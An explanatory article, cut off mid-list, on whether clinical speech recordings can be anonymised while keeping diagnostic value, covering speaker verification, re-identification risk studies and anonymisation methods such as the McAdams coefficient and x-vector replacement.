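# Can speech be stripped of identity while keeping clinical meaning intact?

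## What a voice recording contains and how machines recognise speakers

Voice anonymisation alters a speech recording so that nobody can recognise the speaker, while keeping information that someone still needs, such as the words. It matters wherever people share speech, especially in medicine, where patients' recordings are useful for research but hard to share.

A clinic might record a few hundred patients reading the same short text aloud, some with Parkinson's disease and some without. A research group elsewhere might then ask for the recordings to train a program that detects the disease from speech. If the clinic deletes names, birth dates and record numbers from the files, can it send them?

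*Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026) reviews 65 articles on the ethics, law and social effects of such data. Patients can record their speech quickly and cheaply at home, and researchers have already used recordings to study Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, autism and depression. But few voice datasets exist for clinical use, many of those are incomplete, and several groups have called for large, standardised ones.

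*Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 48,226 recordings from 1,370 people at five sites in the United States and Canada. The tasks include holding a single vowel and reading the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in speech clinics. The team removed names, calendar dates and any location finer than a state or province, but still left the audio out of the release. Researchers who want the audio have to apply separately, with a signature from their institution. The team did publish spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies over time, but first dropped every second time slice to make speakers harder to identify.

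This caution exists because the voice is itself an identifier. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists "finger and voice prints" alongside names and telephone numbers. Anyone with another recording of a patient, such as a podcast or an old voicemail, can compare the two. *Privacy in Speech Technology* (Bäckström, 2023) gives examples of the harm: a stalker could link someone's work profile to their posts in an online support group, or an insurer could raise a premium after hearing signs of depression. Bäckström also points out that in a command to a phone, the words are the message and the speaker's state of health is private, but when a doctor analyses a recording for disease, health is the message and the words may be private.

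### Source and filter

When we speak, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds, two small bands of tissue in the larynx, vibrate. As they open and close, they release a rapid series of puffs of air, which are the source of the sound. The number of puffs per second is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. In *Standardization of acoustic measures for normal voice patterns*, it averaged 120 hertz (cycles per second) for men and 206 for women on a sustained "ah". Men's voices are lower because their vocal folds are longer. The source also has energy at whole multiples of the fundamental frequency, called harmonics, so a voice at 100 hertz also has energy at 200, 300, 400 and so on.

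The sound then travels through the throat, mouth and nose, which together make up the vocal tract. The air in the tract resonates at certain frequencies, the formants. Harmonics near a formant come through strongly and those in between come through weakly, so the tract works as a filter. Fitch, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, give a rough formula for a tube of even width that is closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips:

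F = n × c / 4L, with n = 1, 3, 5, …

Here c is the speed of sound in warm, humid air, about 350 metres per second, and L is the length of the tract. A tract of 17 centimetres, about average for a man, has its first three formants near 515, 1,540 and 2,570 hertz. A tract of 14 centimetres, about average for a woman, has them near 625, 1,875 and 3,125 hertz.

A real vocal tract varies in width along its length, and speakers constantly reshape it with the tongue, lips and jaw. Each new shape shifts the lower formants, which produces the different vowels. The same few frequencies therefore carry information about both the vowel and, through their overall spacing, the length of the speaker's vocal tract. An anonymiser (a system that performs voice anonymisation) has to change the information about tract length while keeping the vowel.

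Length also accounts for much of a voice's timbre, or colour. Fitch and colleagues compare it to a cello and a violin playing the same note. The fundamental frequency is identical, but the cello's larger body resonates lower, so the two sound clearly different. Source and filter are largely independent in speech. A person can change either the pitch or the vowel while holding the other constant, and an engineer can likewise shift a recording's resonances without changing its pitch.

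Prosody is the pattern of pitch, loudness and timing across a sentence, including the lengths of syllables and pauses. Changing it can turn a statement into a question. It differs between speakers, and some illnesses flatten or slow it.

Clinicians distinguish voice from speech. Bensoussan and colleagues define voice as the sound that the larynx and resonating cavities produce, and speech as that sound shaped by the tongue, lips and jaw, with intonation added. A patient who has had a stroke may slur every word and still have a normal voice. A recording combines voice and speech in a single waveform, along with room noise and the effects of the microphone.

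### From a recording to a speaker vector

A speaker verifier is a program that scores how likely two recordings are to come from the same person. Current verifiers turn each recording into a speaker vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that represents the speaker's voice, and then compare the vectors.

*Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) describes one of the most accurate speaker-recognition systems. The system cuts the recording into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, with a new slice every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in 80 frequency bands. Ten seconds of reading become about a thousand slices. These go into w2v-BERT 2.0, a neural network of roughly 600 million adjustable weights, already trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech in 143 languages. Each of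 its 24 layers recomputes the description of every slice using the slices around it. The system collects the output of all the layers and pools it over time, emphasising the slices that help most to tell speakers apart. The result is a single list of 256 numbers, however long the recording.

Developers train the network on recordings labelled by speaker, adjusting its weights until vectors from one person point in nearly the same direction and vectors from different people point in different ones. They do not decide in advance what each number should stand for. The x-vector, an older design, works on the same principle. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 512 numbers, produced by a network that learned to tell 7,232 speakers apart. After training, the developers discard the list of speakers and keep the vector,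 which also works for people who were not in the training data. Any lasting trait that helps to separate speakers can end up in such a vector, including an accent and, presumably, a hoarseness that has lasted for years.

To compare two vectors a and b, most verifiers compute the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With two numbers per vector the arithmetic is easy. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the top line is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) the top line is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. A value near 1 means that the vectors point the same way and the speaker is probably the same.

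### The equal error rate

A verifier accepts two recordings with a similarity of 0.55 as the same speaker only if that score meets a threshold someone has chosen. It makes a false match when it accepts recordings from different speakers, and a missed match when it rejects recordings from the same speaker. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

Suppose a verifier scores ten pairs of recordings in which both come from the same person, and ten pairs in which they do not (the numbers are invented):

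- Same speaker: 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58, 0.47, 0.35
- Different speakers: 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.38, 0.31, 0.27, 0.20, 0.14, 0.08, 0.02

| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.70 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

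At a threshold of 0.50 the two rates are equal, and their shared value, here 20%, is the equal error rate (EER). If every same-speaker pair had scored higher than every different-speaker pair, some threshold would have separated them perfectly and the EER would have been 0%. An anonymiser is designed to make the two sets of scores overlap. When they overlap completely, any threshold that accepts half of one set accepts about half of the other, so the EER is 50% and the verifier does no better than chance. A higher EER therefore means better privacy.

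At the equal error rate (EER), missed and false matches occur at the same rate, but their counts can differ. The 2024 test data that Tomashenko and colleagues describe contain 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs, so an EER of 20% would mean about 200 missed matches and more than 4,000 false ones.

The best verifiers now make almost no errors on unaltered speech, at least on the usual test, which uses VoxCeleb1, a collection of YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities. According to *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), the i-vector, an early kind of speaker vector, had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.8% on this test, and the later ECAPA-TDNN network reduced it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues reached 0.12%.

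Recognising speakers is harder outside the conditions of that test. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, tested 18 public verifiers in 11 kinds of situation, including distant microphones, background noise, whispering and recordings made years apart. The best verifier, built on the same pretrained network that Li and colleagues used, had an average EER of 9.96%. On VoxCeleb clips, the verifiers' average EER fell from 31.2% with half a second of speech to 4.7% with three seconds. Even the strongest systems had an EER of around 26% when the two recordings belonged to different genres.

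This is probably little comfort to the clinic, because a patient who reads a passage in a quiet room supplies far more than three seconds of clean speech. An attacker (whoever tries to find out which person spoke) may have only a noisy clip from somewhere else to compare it with, and the 0.12% figure would then greatly overstate the risk to the patient. But an error rate of 10% or even 25% is still far below the 50% expected from guessing, and nobody can promise the patient that the attacker's clip will be poor.

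### Checking that the words survive

An anonymiser that replaced every recording with silence would hide the speaker perfectly, so researchers also measure what is left. For the words they use a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, and compute its word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the correct transcript

If the patient said "I have no pain when swallowing" and the recogniser returns "I have pain when swallowing", one word of six is missing and the word error rate is about 17%. The measure counts every word equally, although losing "no" reverses what the patient reported. It also doesn't measure how the words sounded. A synthetic voice could read out a perfect transcript and score 0% with no trace of the patient's tremor.

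### Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and de-identification

American health law uses the term "de-identification". Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a hospital can de-identify its data in two ways. It can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, provided it does not know that the rest could still identify someone, or it can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The US Department of Health and Human Services accepts that some risk remains either way.

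Pseudonymised data can still be traced back to a person. For example, a clinic pseudonymises its files when it replaces each name with a code and locks away the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes pseudonymisation on its *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* page as a safeguard that weakens the link between data and person without aiming to remove it. Anonymisation removes the link, and EU data protection law no longer applies to the result.

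Whether data can still be linked to a person can depend on who holds it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, give the example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts do not identify anyone by themselves. The hospital may still be able to tell whose they are, but whether they are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could find out.

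Speech researchers use "anonymisation" and "pseudonymisation" differently from lawyers. In Bäckström's definitions, which came out of a 2021 workshop, anonymisation means converting one voice into another to conceal private information, and pseudonymisation is a reversible form of this. Voice anonymisation in this sense is a procedure, and its output may not be legally anonymous. Changing the voice also solves only part of the problem because, as Tomashenko and colleagues note, the words and background sounds can identify a speaker too. For example, a patient who mentions their street and employer is easy to identify even if their voice has been changed.

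Much of the evidence on how well anonymisation works comes from the VoicePrivacy initiative, formed in 2020, which held challenges in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Teams submit anonymisers, which are tested on common data. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, defines the current task as concealing the speaker while preserving the words and the emotional state.

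Diagnosis is not on that list, so the clinic needs answers to two separate questions. The first is whether the anonymiser hides the speaker, and from whom. A colleague who overhears the recording is easier to fool than a speaker verifier, and an attacker who has a copy of the anonymiser and has trained a verifier on its output is the hardest of the three to fool. The second is whether the clinical meaning survives, and for which use. A program that looks for dementia in word choice and pauses may work on a recording that has lost all the roughness of the original voice, but the same recording would be useless to a laryngologist looking for a lesion on the vocal folds.

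## What identifies a patient and what carries a diagnosis

Identity in a clinical recording is any information that lets someone link it to a particular person. Much of it is in the sound of the voice, but some is also in the rhythm of the speech, the words, the details the clinic stores with the file, and sometimes the illness itself.

### Carriers of identity

Timbre is probably the strongest carrier of identity, because an adult's vocal tract keeps much the same size and shape for decades, though surgery can change it. *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2024) compared recordings of six Dutch patients from before and after operations for mouth cancer. A speaker verifier had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.00% on the recordings from before surgery. This rose to 6.35% when the researchers added recordings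 from the first month after surgery, and to 3.50% when they instead added ones from about six months after. The patients became a little harder to recognise, while six others with early-stage tumours hardly changed.

A voice also conveys traits that many people share. Malo and colleagues report evidence that a recording alone can reveal a speaker's sociodemographic attributes. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) models an attacker who tries to identify speakers using classifiers for four such attributes.

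Prosody, and timing in particular, differs between people in ways that a program can learn. In *Rhythm Features for Speaker Identification*, Mehlman, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) used a speech recogniser to time each letter in a recording. They then wrote the recording as a string, repeating each letter once for every 20 milliseconds it lasted and marking silences with a blank. A neural network given only these strings picked the right person out of 1,166 audiobook readers 39% of the time, compared with about 0.09% for guessing. It was right only 3% of the time among 1,251 celebrities speaking in interviews. The team attributes the difference to people reading aloud in a fairly steady way but changing their rhythm with their mood, audience and subject. Timing should therefore link two clinic recordings of the same patient better than it links a clinic recording to a podcast. Some of the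 39% may also come from the words, since the strings preserve spelling.

Changing a voice's timbre leaves its timing unchanged. In *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024) found that the durations of individual speech sounds can reveal who is speaking even after anonymisation.

Words identify people most obviously through names, places and life stories. A patient who describes the accident that injured them may be the only person it happened to. Turns of phrase also help identify a speaker. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, gave large language models pairs of podcast transcripts and asked how likely it was that the same person was speaking in both. With about 200 words from one episode and 20 utterances from another, the two best models had equal error rates of 25% to 29%. Those rates are poor for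 a speaker verifier, but the models had only the text. Their error rates rose when the researchers cut the 200 words to 50.

How much patients' words reveal about their identity depends on what the clinic asks them to do. If they all read the same passage, the words reveal almost nothing about who is speaking. The risk is higher if each person reads a different text. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) shows that the mix of speech sounds in an audiobook gives an attacker clues about which reader is speaking. The risk is greatest in long, free conversation, and *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025) criticises anonymisation research for testing mainly on short utterances without context, where this risk is hard to detect.

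The disorder itself can identify someone if it is rare or distinctive. Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, note that people with rare speech disorders or unusual accents may be easier to match across datasets. If only one person in a region has a particular disorder, anyone who recognises it by ear can identify the speaker. A common disorder may make patients harder to identify, because those who share an abnormality sound more alike. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) warns that an average EER can hide highly vulnerable individuals, although it also found that few speakers are easy to recognise under every attack.

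Finally, information other than the voice can help identify a patient. A microphone or a room leaves traces in the sound, and two recordings with the same traces probably come from the same place. Research datasets also attach other information to the audio. *Digital speech-based markers to advance prognosis in Alzheimer's disease* describes SpeechDx, a planned collection of about 4,000 hours of speech. It links each recording to the date and time of the session and to the participant's medical history, demographic details, test scores, brain imaging and blood results. The portal in *Listener effort measures clinically meaningful change of dysarthria in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* gives each participant a code that links all their recordings. Researchers need this code to follow the disease, but it also lets an attacker collect more speech from each person.

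Such details can single people out without any audio. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* describes a simulation that revealed facts from synthetic patient records one at a time, as a doctor does when presenting a case. By the end, fewer than five records still matched for about 80% of the patients. Reaching that point took a median of seven facts, or four if the rare ones came first. An anonymiser changes only the sound of speech, so it leaves these details in place.

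### Measuring the risk on patients' recordings

Wiepert and colleagues imagined someone who collects speech from named people online and uses it to try to name as many speakers as possible in a shared clinical dataset. Testing this directly would have required clinical recordings and online clips of the same patients. No such dataset existed, so they split the problem in two.

Researchers tested how the number of candidates affects the risk, using interviews with more than 7,000 celebrities. The attacker had named recordings of between 1,000 and 7,205 people and tried to identify between 150 and 1,000 unnamed speakers. Only five of the unnamed speakers were also in the named recordings. With about 160,000 pairs to compare, the attacker correctly identified two of the five on average and almost never named the wrong person. As the number of pairs grew, the number of correct matches stayed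 level, but there was about one more false match for every 2.5 million pairs. At 3 million pairs there was roughly one false match for each correct one, and at 6 million there were 1.4 false matches for each correct one. An attacker who cannot tell which matches are correct learns little from them.

To test the effect of the speech task, the team used recordings of 941 Mayo Clinic patients, nearly all with abnormal speech. The attacker had named recordings of 500 patients repeating sentences and tried to identify 55 unnamed patients, five of whom were among the 500. When the unnamed patients were also repeating a sentence, there were 0.54 false matches for each correct one. The ratio was 1.09 for a reading passage, 8 for rapid repetition of a syllable such as "puh", and 98.5 for a single held vowel, which makes the attack useless. But when the attacker's named recordings were also held vowels,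 the ratio for vowels fell to 0.39. So a held vowel can identify a patient, but the attacker needs another held vowel to compare it with, and people seldom post those online.

The attack on patients produced more false matches than the celebrity results would suggest, since they imply almost none among only 27,500 pairs. Wiepert and colleagues suspect this happened because the patients all said the same sentence, their disorders made them less distinct, and their recordings were fewer and shorter. The attacker's acceptance threshold was also less strict in the patient experiment. The celebrity figures probably overstate the risk, because the network that computed the speaker vectors had already trained on most of the celebrity recordings.

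Wiepert and colleagues concluded that the practical risk is small when the search is large. But a stalker or an insurer usually has one person in mind, and comparing one voice with a dataset of 1,000 recordings takes only 1,000 comparisons. They acknowledge that a patient who tells people about taking part in a study reduces the attacker's list of candidates to one. An attacker with no particular target can also reduce the number of comparisons. If half the speakers in each set being compared are men, comparing men only with men removes three quarters of the pairs.

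An older German study asked whether patients are easier to recognise than healthy people. Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, had nearly 200 hours of recordings from 3,849 people, 2,102 of them patients. Adults read a fable aloud and children named pictures. The patients had one of four conditions:

- dysarthria, in which damage to the nervous system impairs control of the speech muscles;
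- dysphonia, a disorder of the voice itself;
- dysglossia, in which a change to the structure of the mouth, here after surgery on the face or jaw, distorts speech;
- cleft lip and palate, an incomplete closure of the lip or the roof of the mouth from birth.

The team trained a speaker verifier on four fifths of the speakers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different splits. The best-known result is a mean equal error rate (EER) of 0.89%. The paper reports this for 2,581 patients, but the study had fewer patients than that, so the group may have included healthy speakers. The EER was 0.90% for a mixed group of 3,000 patients and healthy people.

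To compare disorders, the team used equal groups of 85 adults or 124 children. Fewer speakers to train on meant higher error rates throughout.

| Group | Headset | Mean EER |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | Plantronics | 3.12% |
| Dysarthria | Plantronics | 2.91% |
| Dysglossia | dnt | 3.05% |
| Dysphonia | Logitech | 2.40% |
| Healthy children | Plantronics | 5.72% |
| Cleft lip and palate | Plantronics | 7.82% |
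| Cleft lip and palate | dnt | 5.25% |

Among adults, only the group with dysphonia differed significantly from the healthy speakers, and the authors concluded that these patients face a higher risk of being identified. The evidence for this is thin because the dysphonia group used a different headset from the healthy adults, was on average 35 years older, and consisted mostly of men. Among the children with a cleft, changing the headset alone changed the EER by more than two and a half points, over three times the gap between the dysphonia group and the healthy adults. The study does establish that a speech disorder gives little protection against being identified. Across 3,000 speakers, the correlation between intelligibility and EER was zero.

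Newer measurements agree, at least for Parkinson's disease. Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech*, tested a verifier on unaltered sentences from two Spanish-language datasets. The EER was 1.2% for people with Parkinson's and 1.0% for healthy speakers in the Colombian dataset, and 1.6% and 1.4% in the one from Spain. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, report a much higher EER of 31.8% for a corpus of dysarthric speech. But this is weak evidence that dysarthria hides a speaker's identity, because the figure is an average over 12 models, five of which were not trained to recognise speakers, and they have not verified how the underlying results came about.

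The low figures have a weakness too, since they may partly reflect recording conditions. Franzreb and colleagues split each patient's recordings in half and matched the halves, and for free speech both halves came from one recording. The verifier could therefore use the room and the microphone as well as the voice, which an attacker with a clip recorded elsewhere could not do.

### Levels of clinical meaning

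"Clinical meaning" covers several things, and a recording can keep some while losing others. The most obvious is what the patient says, such as where it hurts, when it started and which drugs they take, and a transcript keeps this.

The next level is a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether the speaker has Parkinson's disease. Many detection programs are built for this, and one clue is enough if it separates people who have the disease from people who don't.

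Measuring severity requires more, because the measure has to place the patient on a scale and show whether they are getting worse. *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech* (2026) points out that the usual scales measure different things and are not comparable across cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Programs are also still bad at grading severity. *CANDOR* (2026) gives results as macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every severity grade equally. The plausible range was 0.32 to 0.48 for 212 people with Parkinson's, only four of them severe, and 0.30 to 0.73 for 60 people with cerebral palsy. Because these ranges are so wide on original speech, a test of this size would detect only a large loss from anonymisation.

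The most demanding level is the detailed signs a clinician hears, such as a tremor, a breathy onset or air escaping through the nose. They let a doctor judge where the problem lies and whether a treatment is working. Changes due to health are often slight and, according to *Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples*, mixed with the speaker's other traits and the effects of recording and analysis choices.

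A clinical marker is a measurable feature of speech that is relevant to diagnosing a condition or judging its severity. The table lists typical markers for seven conditions and the identity-carrying features they share. The conditions overlap, since Parkinson's disease often causes dysarthria.

| Condition | Typical markers | Shared with identity |
|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria | Imprecise consonants, distorted vowels, slow or uneven rate | Timbre (through the formants), timing |
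| Dysphonia | Roughness, breathiness, strain, unstable pitch | Timbre and pitch |
| Dysglossia | Distortion of particular sounds, altered resonance | Timbre, very closely |
| Cleft lip and palate | Nasal resonance, weak consonants, air escaping through the nose | Timbre, very closely |
| Parkinson's disease | Flat pitch and loudness, tremor, pitch breaks, altered pauses, rushes of fast speech | Prosody and pitch; timbre less |
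| Stuttering | Repeated or prolonged sounds, blocks | Timing; timbre hardly at all |
| Dementia | Long pauses, trouble finding words, vague or repetitive content | Words and timing |

Few of these conditions are diagnosed from a single marker. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) found that, in 211 people with Parkinson's, the distinctions between different types of consonant all became somewhat less clear with severity, and none stood out. The range of their vowels also changed with severity. Older clinical descriptions of Parkinson's speech, which *Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's* (2024) draws on, emphasise monotonous pitch and loudness. In dementia, *Multi-modal data analysis for early detection of alzheimer's disease and related dementias* found that both the manner of speaking and the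 content help classification. An anonymiser can therefore destroy one marker and leave enough of the others for a diagnosis.

Identity and clinical information may also be separable when they share a carrier, just as listeners can recognise a vowel in an unfamiliar voice. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) describes artificial speech that combines four timbres with six speech conditions. Speaker vectors grouped this speech by timbre and mixed up the conditions, while a classifier trained on the conditions grouped it by condition and mixed up the timbres. Separation is harder with real patients, because their timbre and disorder can't be chosen independently. Some people who sell voice diagnostics doubt that it can be done. In interviews for *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, one founder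 said that their company could not change a voice without making it useless.

### Three senses of "preserved"

When a paper reports that anonymisation preserved a diagnosis, it may mean one of three things.

Keeping clinical meaning intact may mean that a detector trained on original speech still works on anonymised speech. A patient who wants to send a disguised recording to an existing service needs this. It is a severe test, because the anonymiser may leave the marker intact but shift it outside the range the detector has learned.

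Or it may mean that a detector works once its developers have retrained it on anonymised speech. This sense suits a hospital that shares data so that others can build new detectors. It shows that some difference between patients and healthy people remains, though not which one. The two senses can give very different scores. Franzreb and colleagues tested kNN-VC, an anonymiser that replaces each short slice of speech with the most similar slices from another speaker. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of patients found with the share of alarms that are right. A perfect score is 100. On the Colombian sentences, a detector trained on original speech scored 79 on the originals and 54 on the anonymised versions. After retraining, it scored 76 on anonymised speech.

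The third sense is that a clinician reaches the same judgement. Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech*, tested this with a phoniatrician (a doctor who specialises in voice and speech disorders) with 35 years of experience. The doctor graded 180 speakers from 0 (no disorder) to 3 (severe), before and after anonymisation, without knowing which version was playing. The grade stayed the same for 144 of them. Clinicians can also grade the same original recording differently on two occasions, so this figure needs to be compared with how often that happens.

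Speech can keep its clinical meaning in any one of these senses while losing it in another. A clinician may be able to ignore a metallic sound that makes a program trained on clean audio fail. A retrained program may still succeed by using the length of pauses when the sign that the clinician listens for is gone. Identical grades can also rest on different evidence. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report that noise from the anonymiser could be mistaken for hoarseness.

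### Hard cases

Suppose a patient who stutters says "I I I want to go home", and a speech recogniser writes "I want to go home". The word error rate is 29% against an exact transcript, because two of the seven words are missing, but 0% against a transcript that leaves out the repetitions. An anonymiser that relies on the recogniser's output would be perfect by the second measure. It would serve a doctor who only needs to know where the patient wants to go, but a speech therapist would lose the stutter needed for a diagnosis. Whisper, the recogniser that Franzreb and colleagues used, drops stutters, and it also drops hesitations, which matter to someone studying dementia.

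A tremor is less clear-cut. kNN-VC smoothed the pitch in the Parkinson's recordings, presumably by removing tremors and pitch breaks, but left the pauses almost unchanged. A retrained detector can still use the pauses to make a yes-or-no diagnosis. But a neurologist who wants to know whether a new drug has reduced the tremor would hear a steady voice and might wrongly conclude that it had, when the original recording could have settled the question.

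A diagnosis can even survive anonymisation by accident. Franzreb and colleagues also tried transcribing the speech and having a synthetic voice read it out, which removes every trace of the patient's own voice. In the dataset from Spain, a retrained detector still scored 64 on sentences, against 86 for the original speech. The team suspects that the detector had learned the recogniser's recurring mistakes, because the recogniser struggles more with Parkinson's speech. For two of the sentences, the recogniser made no mistakes with healthy speakers. If so, Parkinson's can still be partly detected from a recording in which no clinician could hear any sign of it. Whether that counts as preserving clinical meaning depends on the use, and for a patient who also wanted to hide the illness, it would be a leak.

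If an anonymiser gives a patient a completely new timbre but leaves a very rare speech disorder unchanged, a speaker verifier might not match the altered recording to the patient, and the patient's clinician would reach the same judgement as before. But a neighbour who knows of only one person who speaks that way would still recognise the patient from the clinical signs that made the recording worth sharing.

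## Anonymising by altering the signal or the speaker vector

The obvious way to disguise a voice is to change its timbre and leave the words, pitch and timing alone. The organisers of the first VoicePrivacy challenge gave entrants two anonymisers that try to do this. One, the McAdams method, uses a formula to shift the resonances of the patient's voice and needs no training data. The other replaces the patient's speaker vector with a new one, and neural networks then generate the same sounds in the new voice.

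### The McAdams method

The formula comes from electronic music. A synthesiser can build a tone by adding harmonics, and raising the frequency of every harmonic to a power α, the McAdams coefficient, changes the tone's timbre. Patino, Tomashenko and colleagues (2020) applied a similar change to the resonances of speech in *Speaker anonymisation using the McAdams coefficient*.

The program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, because the vocal tract hardly moves within a few hundredths of a second. To each frame it fits a linear predictor, which estimates every sample of the sound from the 20 samples before it:

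estimate of s[n] = a₁ × s[n−1] + a₂ × s[n−2] + … + a₂₀ × s[n−20]

Here s[n] is the nth sample, and the program chooses the weights a₁ to a₂₀ that make the estimates as accurate as possible. A resonance makes sound ring on in a regular, predictable way, so the weights end up describing the resonances of the vocal tract. The program sets aside the residual, which is the part of the sound that the formula doesn't predict. The residual holds much of the vocal-fold signal, including the puffs of air and the hiss of escaping breath.

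Next, the program finds the poles, which are the 20 solutions of this equation:

z²⁰ − a₁z¹⁹ − a₂z¹⁸ − … − a₂₀ = 0

Most of them are complex numbers, which come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair corresponds loosely to one resonance. A complex pole has a length and an angle φ. The length determines how sharp the resonance is, and the angle determines its frequency:

frequency = φ × sampling rate / 2π

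In a recording with 16,000 samples per second, an angle of π is 8,000 hertz, the highest frequency that such a recording can hold.

The program now replaces each angle φ with φ^α and moves the mirror-image pole to match. It leaves any real-valued poles where they are. Then it turns the poles back into weights, passes the stored residual through the new filter, and joins the frames together again. With α = 0.8, three resonances of a typical male voice move like this:

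| Original resonance | Angle φ | φ^0.8 | New resonance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 0.196 | 0.272 | 692 Hz | +38% |
| 1,500 Hz | 0.589 | 0.655 | 1,667 Hz | +11% |
| 3,500 Hz | 1.374 | 1.290 | 3,284 Hz | −6% |

A resonance at an angle of 1 radian, about 2,546 hertz, doesn't move, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. All the others move towards it. A shorter vocal tract would instead raise every resonance by the same percentage, so the altered voice doesn't match that of a larger or smaller person, which may be part of why it sounds processed.

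Patino and colleagues first used α = 0.8 for every speaker. Anyone who knows this can undo most of the change by raising the angles to the power 1.25 (1/0.8). They then drew α at random for each speaker, and the version in the 2024 challenge draws a new α between 0.5 and 0.9 for each utterance. This makes reversal harder, but the attacker still has only one number to guess.

The further α falls below 1, the larger the shift and the harder the speech is to understand. A speech recogniser had a word error rate of 8.45% on the original recordings. This rose to 13.7% when α was between 0.8 and 0.9, and to 45% when it was between 0.5 and 0.9. Retraining the recogniser on anonymised speech reduced the 45% to 9.6%, so most of the words were still recoverable, but in a form the original recogniser had not learned.

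The method doesn't change pitch, timing or the residual, so a tremor, a flat melody, a long pause or a stutter should remain, as should much of the roughness of a hoarse voice. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used this method in their test with a phoniatrician.

Markers that depend on resonances are at more risk. In a man's speech, the second formant runs from roughly 800 hertz in "oo" to 2,200 in "ee". With α = 0.8 those limits become about 1,009 and 2,265 hertz, so the range shrinks by 10%, and with α = 0.5 it shrinks by a third. A narrow second-formant range is a sign of dysarthria, so a program that measures it might rate the patient as worse than they are. If α changes from one recording to the next, the measure could rise or fall even though the patient has not changed.

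The same untouched features also help an attacker. The output is the patient's own voice with its resonances moved, not a pseudo-speaker, meaning an artificial or borrowed voice. Patino and colleagues concede that a human listener may be harder to fool than a program because the pitch is unchanged, though they argue that speaker verifiers rarely use pitch. Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*, found that voices altered by signal processing stayed easy to tell apart. A verifier trained on such voices can learn to ignore the shift, much as it learns to ignore a change of microphone. Against the strongest attacker that Miao and colleagues tested, the method had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.71%, barely above the 3.91% for unaltered speech.

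In 2020, one team tried to hide more of the speaker's identity by also reducing the radius of every pole to 97.5% of its original value. By the standard formula, this widens each resonance by about 130 hertz. Nasal speech also tends to have broad resonances, so this could be a problem for patients with a cleft palate.

### Replacing the speaker vector

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Speaker Anonymization Using X-vector and Neural Waveform Models*, started from an assumption: a recording can be split into features that describe what someone is saying and features that describe who is saying it. If so, an anonymiser can change the second group and keep the first. The main baseline of the 2020 challenge builds on their design and works in four steps:

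1. It extracts three things from the recording. The first is a set of content features, 256 numbers for each slice of sound, taken from a narrow layer inside a speech recogniser and meant to describe which speech sound the person is making. The second is the pitch of each slice. The third is the speaker's x-vector.
2. It compares the x-vector with those of a pool of other people, 560 women and 600 men reading audiobooks, and finds the 200 that are farthest away.
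3. It picks 100 of those 200 at random and averages them, number by number. The average is the x-vector of the pseudo-speaker.
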